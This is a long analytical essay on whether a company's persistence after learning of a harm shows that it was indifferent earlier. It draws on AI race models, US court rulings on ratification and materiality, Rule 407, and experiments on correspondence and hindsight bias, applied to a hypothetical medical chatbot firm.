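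Theorists disagree about whether a severe enough danger stops a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe is, because it would harm winner and loser alike, and holding back does not spare a player if its rival goes ahead. Even a dramatic warning is then unlikely to change anyone's conduct unless it also changes what the players stand to gain or lose. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result, partly because the firms in their model watch and respond to each other, so a firm that pauses can count on its rival's own interest in avoiding disaster. Persistence after a warning is almost no evidence about motives if the pessimistic model is right, but if Fudenberg and Koh's model is right, whether firms persist depends on how dangerous they believe the situation to be.

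Lack of trust can also keep two states racing even if both would rather pause together, because each fears pausing alone (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks because of their rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 participants in a game about developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more but raised their chance of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they fell behind. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

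But players who chose unsafe development in the first round, before seeing their opponent act, were also more likely to choose it later. That supports the critic, since players' early choices did reflect something lasting about them. None of these patterns is firmly established, because Fernández Domingos and Han found them in exploratory analysis after their preregistered hypotheses failed.

AI labs often cite competition as a reason for not changing course, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them as wanting someone else to intervene. Even if this explanation is true, its effect on the critic's argument depends on when the race began. If the race was already under way at the release, a developer that cared about the harm might have gone ahead despite knowing of it. That developer counts as "indifferent" under the definition used here, even though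 it cared. Its persistence is evidence of what it would have done had it known of the harm, but not of whether it cared. If its rivals appeared only after the release, its persistence is weak evidence of either.

### Private warnings in a race

In most models of AI races, everyone sees the same danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers what happens when a lab learns of a danger before anyone else. Two competing labs each have a private early warning system, such as a set of internal tests. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

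The labs can end up in what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its present state after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its position in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. Suppose each lab would start the project at a 10% risk of disaster if it knew the other would join in, but would wait for 40% if it might be acting alone. If both labs' tests indicate a 25% risk, neither starts it.

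Sharing the evidence may not solve this, because each lab has a reason to distrust the other's warnings. A lab gains ground if its warning makes a rival pause, so the rival may suspect it of exaggerating. A lab that shares only its most alarming results makes this worse, and can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

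However, more transparency does not always help. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another model in which firms can detect whether a rival has stopped. When detection is faster, a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore make an early stop harder until detection is fast enough for it to help.

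If the early-warning model is right, an internal memo describing a danger, followed by no action, does not prove that the lab was indifferent. A more useful sign would be whether the lab invited its rivals or an outside body to check its results, and offered to act if others did. A cautious lab has more reason to do this than an indifferent one, unless the indifferent lab hopes to slow its rivals down.

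### Responsibility for joining the race

Some critics reject competition as an excuse because developers chose to compete. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that matches human abilities across the board, argues that an actor that races gives up much of its ability to stop when tests reveal a danger. Testing then loses much of its value, because learning that a system is unsafe helps little if the developer cannot halt its release. A developer that foresaw this when it joined the race chose the constraint it now cites. Similarly, French's drunk driver could hardly excuse the damage by saying that he was too drunk to steer.

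A developer that says competitive pressure kept it from changing has a weaker defence if it helped create that pressure. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that OpenAI's push for larger models led Google and others to copy and compete with it, and that Anthropic seemed to be following a similar path.

This argument is about responsibility, and a developer can be responsible for a constraint without having been indifferent to the risk. But joining the race is also evidence of whether the developer was indifferent. In *When One Cause Casts Doubt on Another*, Morris and Larrick (1995) found that how much one explanation of an act should reduce belief in another depends partly on whether the two tend to occur together. If indifferent developers are more likely to enter races, learning that a developer was in a race shouldn't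 simply count in its favour.

Suppose 80% of indifferent developers would enter a race and 40% of cautious ones would. Entry then favours indifference by 2 to 1. Persistence under heavy lock-in alone puts the probability that a developer was indifferent at 58%, and adding entry raises it to about 73%. The two entry rates are hard to estimate, because a cautious founder may join a race in the belief that it will happen anyway and that careful companies should be at the front. If cautious founders enter for this reason as often as indifferent ones enter for profit, entry is not evidence of indifference.

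### Which cases observers see

These calculations assume that the observer found the case by chance. But critics hear that a developer persisted because somebody thought it worth reporting, and risks that the developer fixed early rarely make news. Of the flaws that Hasan and colleagues could date fully, about 82 percent had a fixed version available before the public listing. A list of flaws still open when they became public would leave out most of the maintainers' fixes, and even the study could not include flaws that never reached the database.

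An example of persistence can be much weaker evidence if a critic searched for it. Suppose a developer faces 20 public warnings over several years, each time under strong pressure to change and free to do so. A cautious developer persists after any given warning with probability 0.1, and an indifferent developer with probability 0.4. The probability of persisting at least once is then 88% for the cautious developer and almost 100% for the indifferent one. If a critic searches the record for one example of persistence and finds it, the probability that the developer is indifferent should rise from 50% to only about 53%. The same example would have raised it to 80% if the critic had picked the warning at random.

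A count of all 20 warnings is far more useful. If the developer persisted after eight of them, the odds are about 500 to 1 that it is indifferent. If it persisted after four, the observer should be about 72% confident that it is cautious, even though a critic could write a damning article about those four. The calculation treats the warnings as independent, so its odds are too extreme if one contract or rival explains several of the decisions.

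Even a complete count of public warnings leaves out the private ones. Some of those led to unannounced fixes that would count in the developer's favour. The developer may have ignored others, and if the danger never became public, outsiders would not know.

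## How courts infer earlier policy from later conduct

American judges have disagreed for forty years about an inference very close to the critic's. It usually comes up when someone sues a city under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, over a violation by a city employee. Most employers must pay for harm their staff do at work, but in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that under Section 1983 a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Police departments don't have written policies of careless shooting, so a victim has to prove that an unwritten one existed before the injury. Sometimes the best available evidence is how the police chief reacted afterwards.

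### The Borger shooting

The leading case is *Grandstaff v. City of Borger* (1985), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Before dawn on 11 August 1981, police from Borger, Texas, chased Lonnie Cox onto a ranch, shooting at his truck. The gunfire woke the ranch foreman, James Grandstaff, who warned his family and then drove out to help the police. Borger's entire night shift of six officers was there. Officers mistook Grandstaff for Cox and fired on his pickup from two sides without waiting for any hostile act. A shot from a high-powered rifle hit him in the back and killed him.

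A jury awarded his estate and family $1.43 million against four of the officers and the city. The judges disagreed only about the city. The family had proved no earlier incident of misconduct by Borger's police, and had no direct evidence of what the chief, who set the department's policy, had known or thought before that night, but they did have evidence of what followed. The city did not reprimand or dismiss anyone, or admit any error. At trial almost two and a half years later, the officers testified that their policies had not changed. One who had fired at Grandstaff and was still on the force said that nobody had ever criticised his conduct. The chief did not testify, and the city called no witnesses.

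Judge Reavley, writing for two of the three judges, upheld the city's liability. He reasoned that if the shooting had broken the chief's policy, the chief would have reacted once he learned the facts. Since nothing changed, the jury could conclude that the chief accepted the shooting as normal practice for Borger's police, and that he had accepted such recklessness all along. Reavley thought this inaction was stronger evidence about the chief than a dozen earlier incidents of excessive force by individual officers would have been. Courts already used later conduct to prove a discriminatory motive for an earlier employment decision, or the nature of an earlier conspiracy.

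Reavley was in effect estimating a likelihood ratio. A chief who cared about bystanders would very probably have done something after his officers killed one, and a reprimand is easy to issue. But Reavley did not allow for how the lawsuit might have affected the chief's response. He observed that the city had shown no concern except to avoid liability, and counted this against it. A chief who was appalled by the shooting might also have kept quiet if the city's lawyers told him that a reprimand would help the family win. The chief's silence is therefore weaker evidence of indifference than Reavley took it to be.

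Judge Garwood, dissenting on the city's liability, called the inference "too big a leap" because nobody had shown that Borger's police had been reckless before or that city officials had ever condoned recklessness. He also denied that an attitude the chief had never expressed could count as a city "policy". He thought the majority was punishing Borger for being callous after the event, which Section 1983 does not forbid. Garwood's objection to the inference applies equally to Orrin, but his point about policy does not, because a critic's claim concerns Orrin's disposition whether or not anyone expressed it.

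The city then asked the full court to rehear the case. The Fifth Circuit refused in *Grandstaff v. City of Borger* (1986), with five of its fifteen judges dissenting. Judge Hill wrote for the five that a failure to discipline officers might be evidence of a policy from that point on, "but certainly not before". He also argued that under *Monell* the policy has to be the "moving force" behind the violation, and that officers cannot have relied on approval that came only after the shooting. Hill noted some evidence that the Texas Rangers, a state police agency, had investigated. Nobody knew what the Rangers had recommended, and in *Berry v. McLemore* (1982) the court had refused to infer a policy from a city's decision to follow an investigator's advice and leave its police chief unpunished.

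Hill's claim about timing is too strong. People's attitudes usually last longer than a few weeks, so what a chief accepts in September is some evidence of what he would have accepted in July. But Hill was right that a chief who had never thought much about reckless shooting might have decided to stand by his officers only when the city faced a lawsuit. In that case, the policy the majority inferred would have formed only after the shooting.

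### How the Fifth Circuit narrowed the ruling

Two more judges, Higginbotham and Jones, sympathised with Garwood in 1986 but voted against a rehearing because they saw the ruling as a response to unique facts. The court soon adopted much the same view. Jolly (2009) set out the limits in *Peterson v. City of Fort Worth*. Under *Coon v. Ledbetter* (1986), a court may not assume that officers followed official policy merely because their chief defended conduct that turned out to be illegal. Under *Snyder v. Trepagnier* (1998), ratification, the theory that policymakers make an act official by approving it, applies only in "extreme factual situations". In that case, the court refused to apply it to an officer who had shot a fleeing suspect in the back.

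Two Fort Worth officers pulled Kevin Peterson from his truck, where he had been sleeping. By his account, one of them kneed him in the thigh after he was handcuffed. The blow ruptured an artery and put him in hospital for almost two weeks. The police chief investigated and concluded that the officers had complied with department policy, which is closer to open approval than anything in the Borger record. The court still ruled for the city because the facts were not extreme enough.

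A sensible argument for this restriction, though Jolly does not make it, is that an honest mistake about the facts is unlikely to explain why a chief accepted an obvious wrong. In Borger, nobody could deny that the police had killed a man who had come to help them. The officer accused of the knee strike denied it, so the chief may have sincerely believed that nothing improper had happened. But this argument only requires that the facts be clear, and a court that insists on extreme facts will also dismiss cases in which a chief accepted a smaller wrong. District Judge Montalvo, who dissented in part, thought a jury should have decided. He pointed to the chief's testimony that a lack of discipline could amount to tacit approval of excessive force. One officer said she had seen the knee strike, but she never filed the report that department rules required, and nobody disciplined her for that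 either.

Peterson also cited 27 complaints of excessive force over four years. Jolly found that they did not show a policy, because the department had more than 1,500 officers and Peterson had not said how many arrests it made in that time. The department had upheld only four of the complaints, which could mean that most of the others were unfounded or that it had investigated them badly. Jolly allowed that the low number might even favour Peterson. A count of Orrin's wrong doses would be similarly hard to interpret without the number of conversations. Twenty-seven wrong doses in a thousand conversations would be alarming, but in ten million they might be fewer than a human adviser would give.

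In an earlier decision, *Milam v. City of San Antonio* (2004), King explained more carefully what later inaction can prove. Park rangers had stopped Robert Milam as he walked across a golf course. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Milam wrote to many city officials, but nobody disciplined the rangers. A jury found that the city had ratified this arrest, though it had not condoned a pattern of illegal ones. King threw out the verdict, partly because the city's weak response came after the arrest and so could hardly have caused it. However, King accepted that a failure to discipline might help to show what a city's policy already was if other evidence pointed the same way, since policymakers may choose not to discipline an employee who did what they wanted.

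King's account separates cause from evidence, which Hill tended to conflate. A critic of Orrin needs to show only that its silence this year is evidence of its earlier policy. The silence and last year's release of the chatbot may have had the same cause, even though the silence could not have caused the release.

The *Milam* case also shows how the threat of a lawsuit can produce inaction. San Antonio had opened an investigation into the rangers, but stopped it on the advice of its risk-management staff when Milam gave notice that he planned to sue. Milam never heard the results, so to him the city would have looked the same as if it had never cared.

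The court still takes a narrow view of ratification but has not ruled out such claims. The Fifth Circuit (2020) revived one against the city of Madisonville, Texas, that a lower court had dismissed. In September 2025 it rejected a claim that is closer to the critic's case against Orrin. A school district had readopted the same policy after the death that led to the lawsuit, and the Fifth Circuit (2025) held that this did not adequately support an allegation that the district had knowingly ratified any violation.

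A city's later conduct can also count in its favour. In the Fifth Circuit's *Soto v. City of McAllen* (2025), two officers had slammed a man to the ground and kicked him while he was in handcuffs. Both lost their jobs or resigned after disciplinary proceedings for breaking the city's policy on force. The court mentioned this in concluding that no reasonable jury could find that the written policy had authorised their actions.

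### The Ninth Circuit's wider use of later evidence

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, has relied on later evidence more readily. In *Larez v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), officers looking for a murder weapon broke Jessie Larez's nose and wrecked his family's home during a raid. Larez complained to the police department and received a letter signed by the chief, Daryl Gates, saying that the department could sustain none of his allegations.

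The family sued, and a jury awarded them $90,503 in damages for what the six officers had done. The second part of the trial concerned Gates and the city. Gates spent nearly three hours defending his officers' search methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Defends His Officers’ Search Methods in Court*. He then talked to reporters about Larez's injuries and the verdict, and Quimbee's *Larez v. City of Los Angeles* recounts that three newspapers printed his remarks. To show whether a chief encouraged excessive force, the appeals court could "hardly think of better evidence" than such statements. But it ordered a new trial for Gates and the city because the newspaper quotations were hearsay that the jury should not have heard. Critics of companies often depend on reporters' quotations of executives, which call for the same caution. An accurately quoted remark can still be more useful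 than silence, because it may give the speaker's reasons.

The family's expert, a former New York police officer named James Fyfe, compared two years of complaints against Los Angeles officers. The department almost always upheld complaints it brought itself but rarely upheld complaints from citizens, so it was able to discipline officers when it wanted to. A critic of Orrin could similarly compare how the company handles faults its own engineers find with how it handles faults that patients report.

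Reinhardt (1997) extended this reasoning in *Henry v. County of Shasta*. Police in northern California stopped Rolland Henry for broken tail lights, and he refused to sign the ticket and demanded to see a magistrate. Staff at the county jail stripped him and kept him for almost ten hours in a padded cell with a hole in the floor for a toilet. Two other men described nearly identical treatment, one two and a half months after Henry's detention and the other in early 1994, after Henry had sued the county. Reinhardt reasoned that if Borger's failure to punish its officers was evidence of its policy, a county's failure to end such treatment even after being sued was even stronger evidence.

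Judge Rymer dissented because there was no evidence that the sheriff or the county knew about Henry's treatment, or about his lawsuit, by the time of the later incidents. Borger's police chief, by contrast, had known of the trouble there from the start. According to Rymer, only inaction "in the face of knowledge" supports the inference that an unchanged policy had existed all along.

Rymer was right about what the later incidents could show about the sheriff's attitude. But repeated incidents can also show that the jail's staff had a settled practice, whether or not the sheriff knew about it. Unlike Grandstaff's family, Henry also had earlier evidence. The jail's own medical notes recorded that it had dealt with Henry in much the same circumstances in 1986.

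The Ninth Circuit then moved slightly towards Rymer's position by amending its opinion in *Henry v. County of Shasta* (1998). It changed the statement that later evidence "is" highly probative of an earlier policy to say that it "may be". It also added that jurors may infer an earlier policy when a county has received notice of severe violations and continues to ignore them. Rymer still voted to rehear the case.

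The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Section 1983 Claim Against Local Governing Body Defendants*, last updated in August 2026, also focuses on repetition. It allows jurors to find a custom from repeated violations that nobody properly investigated or punished. Judges should include that language only if the plaintiff has substantial evidence of such failures, and isolated incidents are not enough. The instruction would not fit the Borger case easily, since the family there proved the events of only one night.

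### What someone would have done had they known

In police cases, courts ask what a city's policy was. In other areas of law, they ask what someone would have done with information that person lacked, which is closer to the critic's claim about Orrin.

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016, began with the death of a teenager in Massachusetts. Most of the people who had treated her at a mental health clinic lacked the proper licences, and Medicaid, a public insurance programme, had paid the bills. Her parents sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. Under the Act, a false statement counts only if it is "material", meaning that it would tend to influence the decision to pay.

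Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous court that if the government pays a particular claim in full despite actual knowledge that the claimant broke a requirement, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. If it regularly pays that type of claim despite such knowledge, and has signalled no change of position, the evidence is "strong". This reasoning has the same structure as the argument about Orrin. The government kept paying after it learned of a violation, so it would probably have paid had it known from the beginning.

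Much of the later litigation has been about what the government knew. When *Escobar* returned to the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, the judges distinguished knowing that someone has alleged a violation from knowing that a violation occurred. They found no sign that the state's Medicaid agency knew of the clinic's violations when it paid, and they let the parents' case continue. Orrin could likewise read about the wrong doses in a newspaper without believing the report.

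*Campie v. Gilead*, a Ninth Circuit decision from 2017, added further limits. Two former employees alleged that the drug company Gilead had used an ingredient from an unapproved Chinese factory in its HIV medicines and had hidden bad test results. Gilead argued that the violations could not have mattered, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had left the medicines on the market and the government had kept paying for them. The court refused to draw that conclusion at an early stage of the case. The FDA might have many reasons for not withdrawing a drug, and the parties disputed what officials had known and when. Gilead had also stopped using the factory, so later payments were for medicines without the alleged fault. The court also did not want a company to rely on an approval it might have obtained by deceit.

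The case never went to trial, which could have settled what officials knew. In 2018 the government told the Supreme Court that it would seek to have the suit dismissed, partly because both sides might make burdensome demands for FDA documents and testimony. A lower court dismissed the case the following year.

The Fifth Circuit gave continued payment much more weight in *Harman v. Trinity Industries*, also decided in 2017. Trinity had altered the end pieces of its highway guardrails without telling the Federal Highway Administration. A competitor, Joshua Harman, gave the agency a detailed account in 2012, but the agency kept paying for the guardrails. In 2014 it issued a memorandum confirming that the guardrails had been eligible for payment throughout. The court overturned a $663 million judgment against Trinity. Officials had considered the full accusation and answered it in writing, so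 ignorance or inertia could not easily explain why they kept paying.

In *Bibby v. Mortgage Investors Corporation* (2021), by contrast, the Eleventh Circuit had evidence that the Department of Veterans Affairs was locked in. The lender had allegedly charged military veterans forbidden fees on loans that the department guaranteed. The department learned of this but kept honouring the guarantees, as the law required because other investors now held the loans. The court therefore looked at what the department had been free to do, and found that it had reminded lenders of the rules and tightened its audits. A jury could conclude from those steps that the department cared about the fees. The steps Orrin could still take under its contracts are informative for the same reason.

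In employment law, an employer that says it would have dismissed someone for misconduct it discovered later must prove it. The Nashville Banner newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon after 30 years, and she sued for age discrimination. During the case she admitted copying confidential financial documents, and the newspaper said it would have dismissed her at once had it known. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that this could not excuse the dismissal, because the newspaper could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have. The discovery could limit what McKennon recovered, but only if the newspaper proved that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone.

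An employer cannot meet this test only by showing that its rules allowed dismissal. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), the Ninth Circuit looked at the employer's actual practices, because companies often threaten dismissal for misconduct that they then tolerate. The most useful evidence is how the employer treated other workers who had done the same thing. If Orrin claims it would have delayed the release if it had known about the wrong doses, the equivalent evidence is how it handled other serious faults it found before a release. A critic who says Orrin would have gone ahead should have to produce the same kind of evidence.

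The Supreme Court has been stricter about timing when the question is what a defendant actually believed. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about the prices that pharmacies reported to public insurers, it held that what matters is what the pharmacies thought when they submitted their claims, not the justifications they devised later. Later statements may still be evidence of earlier beliefs.

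### Why repairs do not prove earlier fault

Courts apply a different rule when a company changes its product. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person cannot use a later step that would have made the injury less likely to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Suppose a patient takes a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice in March, and Orrin adds a warning in April. The patient's lawyer may not tell the jury about the new warning to show that Orrin was careless in March, but may mention it for some other purposes, for instance if Orrin claims that no warning was feasible.

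One of the two reasons the drafting committee gave for the rule is that repairs are weak evidence of fault, because a careful company may also make them after an accident or a customer's mistake. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world grows wiser as it ages, it must have been foolish before. Orrin's April warning may show only that the company learned something in March. Jurors who already know about an injury may overlook that possibility, since hindsight makes risks seem more obvious than they were.

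The committee conceded that this reason alone would not justify the rule, because a jury could still infer fault from a repair. It gave more weight to public safety, since companies might delay repairs that could be used against them in court. The California Supreme Court doubted this in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a defective vehicle part. It thought a mass manufacturer was unlikely to risk many more injuries and lawsuits just to keep one improvement out of evidence. Federal rule-makers took the opposite position in 1997, when they amended Rule 407 to cover product defects explicitly.

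Rule 407 does not address repairs that a company fails to make, so its effect in police cases can look lopsided. The Ninth Circuit held in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986) that the rule excluded evidence of an internal investigation and disciplinary proceedings against an officer. The same court lets a plaintiff use a failure to discipline as evidence of a city's policy. This difference partly matches the strength of the evidence, since a change made under strong pressure usually reveals less about earlier policy than a refusal to change.

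The rule also weakens the excuse that a fix would look like an admission, because a patient in a federal trial normally could not use the fix as one. The excuse is stronger for not explaining the fault in writing, because many courts have held that the rule does not cover a company's own report on what went wrong. A cautious lawyer might therefore approve the fix but discourage a memo about why it was necessary, so silence about the cause of a fault is weaker evidence of indifference than leaving the fault in place.

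### Applying the courts' conditions to a company

These rules also serve purposes other than finding the truth. *Monell* keeps cities from paying for every wrong their employees commit, and Rule 407 excludes some relevant evidence to encourage repairs. The injured person also usually has the burden of proof. An inference may therefore be sound even if a court refuses to draw it, and a critic outside court may consider evidence that a jury cannot hear. The conditions judges have placed on the inference are still useful, because many of them address other explanations for persistence.

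The condition judges invoke most often is that someone who could have acted knew about the problem. A complaint in Orrin's support queue would not satisfy Rymer, but an email from the head of engineering to the chief executive confirming that the doses were wrong would. Press coverage is stronger evidence of knowledge than the complaint and weaker than the email.

The inference in the Borger case also concerned the same police chief before and after the shooting. If a company's leaders have changed, the inference works only for rules and practices that the new leaders kept.

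The Fifth Circuit's demand for extreme facts is harder to carry over. It is useful mainly because extreme facts rule out honest doubt about whether anything went wrong. If a patient has died after the chatbot recommended ten times the correct dose, and Orrin's own logs show the conversation, its managers cannot plausibly think that nothing happened. They could plausibly think so if the only evidence were one disputed screenshot. But a critic should not ignore clear evidence of a harm merely because the harm is small.

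*Campie* and *Bibby* add that nothing else should explain the continued conduct better. Withdrawing the chatbot might leave patients without reminders, much as withdrawing an HIV medicine might leave patients without treatment. Orrin could avoid that by disabling only the advice about doses.

Finally, later inaction is most persuasive alongside other evidence, as King required, and evidence from before the event is especially valuable. For Orrin, that might be a record of earlier faults that it knowingly shipped. Without such evidence, the critic is relying on one episode of persistence to prove as much as the Borger shooting did, though the facts are usually far less clear.

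## Experiments on judging motives and on standing by a decision

American courts leave much of the inference about motives to jurors. Psychologists who have tested how well ordinary people make such judgments have found that observers tend to read too much into what someone does under pressure, and that people who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. Other experiments, on decision-makers, suggest that making a choice can itself lead people to stick to it. If so, Orrin might keep its chatbot on the market now even though it would not have released it had it known about the wrong doses.

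### Attitudes inferred from assigned essays

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Cuba that either defended or criticised Fidel Castro, and asked them to estimate the writer's true opinion of him. Some students learned that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that an exam question had assigned it. They then ran a similar experiment with 97 students, presenting the essays as opening statements for a college debate in which a team adviser sometimes picked the side. The table gives the average estimates, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

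| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam, question dictated the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate, adviser dictated the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

Essays should reveal little about their writers' opinions if the writers had no choice of side, but the students still saw a large difference between the writers' opinions. The students had understood the adviser's role, since those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also tried tape-recorded speeches about racial segregation on 121 male students. The speaker received a list of stock arguments, so that he could speak fluently without believing what he said. Listeners still inferred his attitude from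 assigned speeches.

Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias, and the finding has replicated well. FORRT's *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that in 2018 the large Many Labs 2 project successfully repeated a later essay study. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* notes that most participants in this research have been American college students, but that their answers on other social psychology topics usually resemble those of other Americans.

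The same results also partly defend the critic. In both Castro experiments, the gap was roughly half as large among students who knew that someone else had picked the side, so they did discount for pressure. It is hard to say whether they should have discounted more, because the writers were fictional and had no real opinions to compare with the estimates. Jones and Harris recognised that a debater could have refused the assignment and that a well-argued essay might signal sincerity, but they still thought students reasoning rationally would have given the pressure more weight. People who know that a contract stops Orrin from changing its chatbot will probably make some allowance for it. But the experimenters told every participant about the constraint, and Orrin's critics may not know of the contract.

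How much an observer learns from an action also depends on what the observer expected. In the debate experiment, students judged the writer of an anti-Castro essay almost the same way whether or not the writer had chosen the side, because they already expected someone like themselves to oppose Castro. Likewise, someone who already assumes that companies put sales first should learn little from Orrin's persistence, whether or not Orrin was free to change.

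Students disagreed most about the assigned essays in favour of Castro. Some seemed to take the essay at face value and others to ignore it. In the debate experiment, seven students judged such an essay without any special preparation, and their estimates of the writer's opinion correlated at 0.93 with their own opinions of Castro. The correlation disappeared among students who had just written an assigned pro-Castro essay themselves. Seven students are too few to establish much, but when two critics disagree about what a constrained company wanted, each may be relying mainly on their own prior views.

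Students did notice when a debater resisted instructions. The average estimate was 33 when the adviser had asked for a defence of Castro and the debater gave a balanced speech instead, compared with about 40 when the adviser had asked for an attack and the debater gave the same balanced speech. What a company does where a constraint leaves it some choice can be informative in the same way, as the Eleventh Circuit thought when it considered the audits a government department had been free to tighten.

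### Knowing how things turned out

Critics usually write about a risk after it has hurt someone, and by then the early signs look clearer than they did beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, measured this effect with about 370 students in Israel. They read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who read, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. Across all the events, telling students that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by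 10.8 percentage points on average.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Similarly, an early complaint in Orrin's support queue could look like a warning that someone ignored once the university team had published, even though it was one odd conversation among thousands when it arrived.

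People find this hard to correct. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. He asked another 94 to guess what students who did not know the outcome had answered, and their estimates were still 8.7 points higher. This second task is close to the critic's task of working out what a company could have foreseen.

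Some of the change may be reasonable, because people can learn from an outcome how likely it was. If the chatbot hurts a patient, everyone should raise their estimate of the danger. But they would be wrong to assume that Orrin had the higher estimate all along.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants, but also two failures, one from 2025. Hindsight bias, the general tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, is unlikely to be caused only by the materials he used, because it also appears in other tasks. The team that ran the 2021 replication also confirmed the bias in a related experiment with 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

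Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments about precautions, which are closer to the complaints people make about companies. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge each winter and raise it if debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator made financial sense only if the chance of a preventable flood in any year was above 10%.

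One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. Only 24% said yes. The others heard the same testimony at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these, 57% found the city liable, although the judge had told them to use the information available when the city made its decision. The judge also warned half of them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Of that half, 56% still found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who weren't warned.

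The size of the difference may be partly due to the setting, since a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the person suing has the burden of proof. They raise the possibility that people underestimate disasters that have not happened yet, which would help the critic. If so, the later group might be closer to the truth about the flood, though still unfair to a city that made the same choice as most people in its position.

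Studies of people with different tasks and training have found similar results. The Jury Expert describes an experiment by Hastie and colleagues in which participants who did not know of an accident put its probability at 0.34 on average, while those who knew put it at 0.59. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which professional judges who knew that harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable, and were more likely to find negligence, than judges who did not know.

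Hindsight bias mostly affects the claim that Orrin *should* have known. It has less effect on the argument about what Orrin would have done *had* it known, because that argument supposes the knowledge. But it can also affect how a critic judges the later conduct. Suppose Orrin ignores the university's report in January and a patient dies in March. A critic writing in April will see the report as proof of a deadly fault. But Orrin's managers may have read a careful paper about a handful of test conversations, and the critic should judge their inaction by what that paper contained.

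### Calling a harm intentional

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, told 78 people in a Manhattan park a story in which a company vice-president proposes a programme that will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit, and the programme goes ahead. 82% said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment. Other people heard the same story with the word "help" in place of "harm". Only 23% said the chairman intentionally helped the environment, although he cared just as little about it.

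Knobe found the same pattern outside business in a second version, which he tried on 42 people. A lieutenant wants to take a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. When his order sends them into enemy fire, 77% of people say he did so intentionally. When it takes them out of enemy fire, only 30% say so. Over both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good. Knobe suggests that this difference may explain why people use the word "intentional" differently in the two cases.

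So when a critic says that a company intentionally harmed people, the word may partly express how bad the harm was, and need not mean that anyone was aiming at it. In this ordinary sense, Orrin may be intentionally exposing patients to wrong doses now, because it knows about them and keeps the chatbot running. But nobody at Orrin knew about the harm before the release, whereas Knobe's chairman knew about the harm before he approved the programme. A critic used to calling the harm intentional this year can easily say the same of the release, when the word did not yet apply.

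The story also gives the chairman's indifference as a fact, in his own words, whereas Orrin's critic is trying to prove that Orrin was indifferent. Knobe asked only about the chairman, so his results don't show whether people would attribute the same intention to the company, or how they would judge a company whose managers disagreed. Orrin's three managers all cared about patients when they voted to leave the chatbot alone. None of them resembled the chairman, but someone who hears only that "Orrin" knew and did nothing may well imagine someone like him.

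### Staying with a failing project

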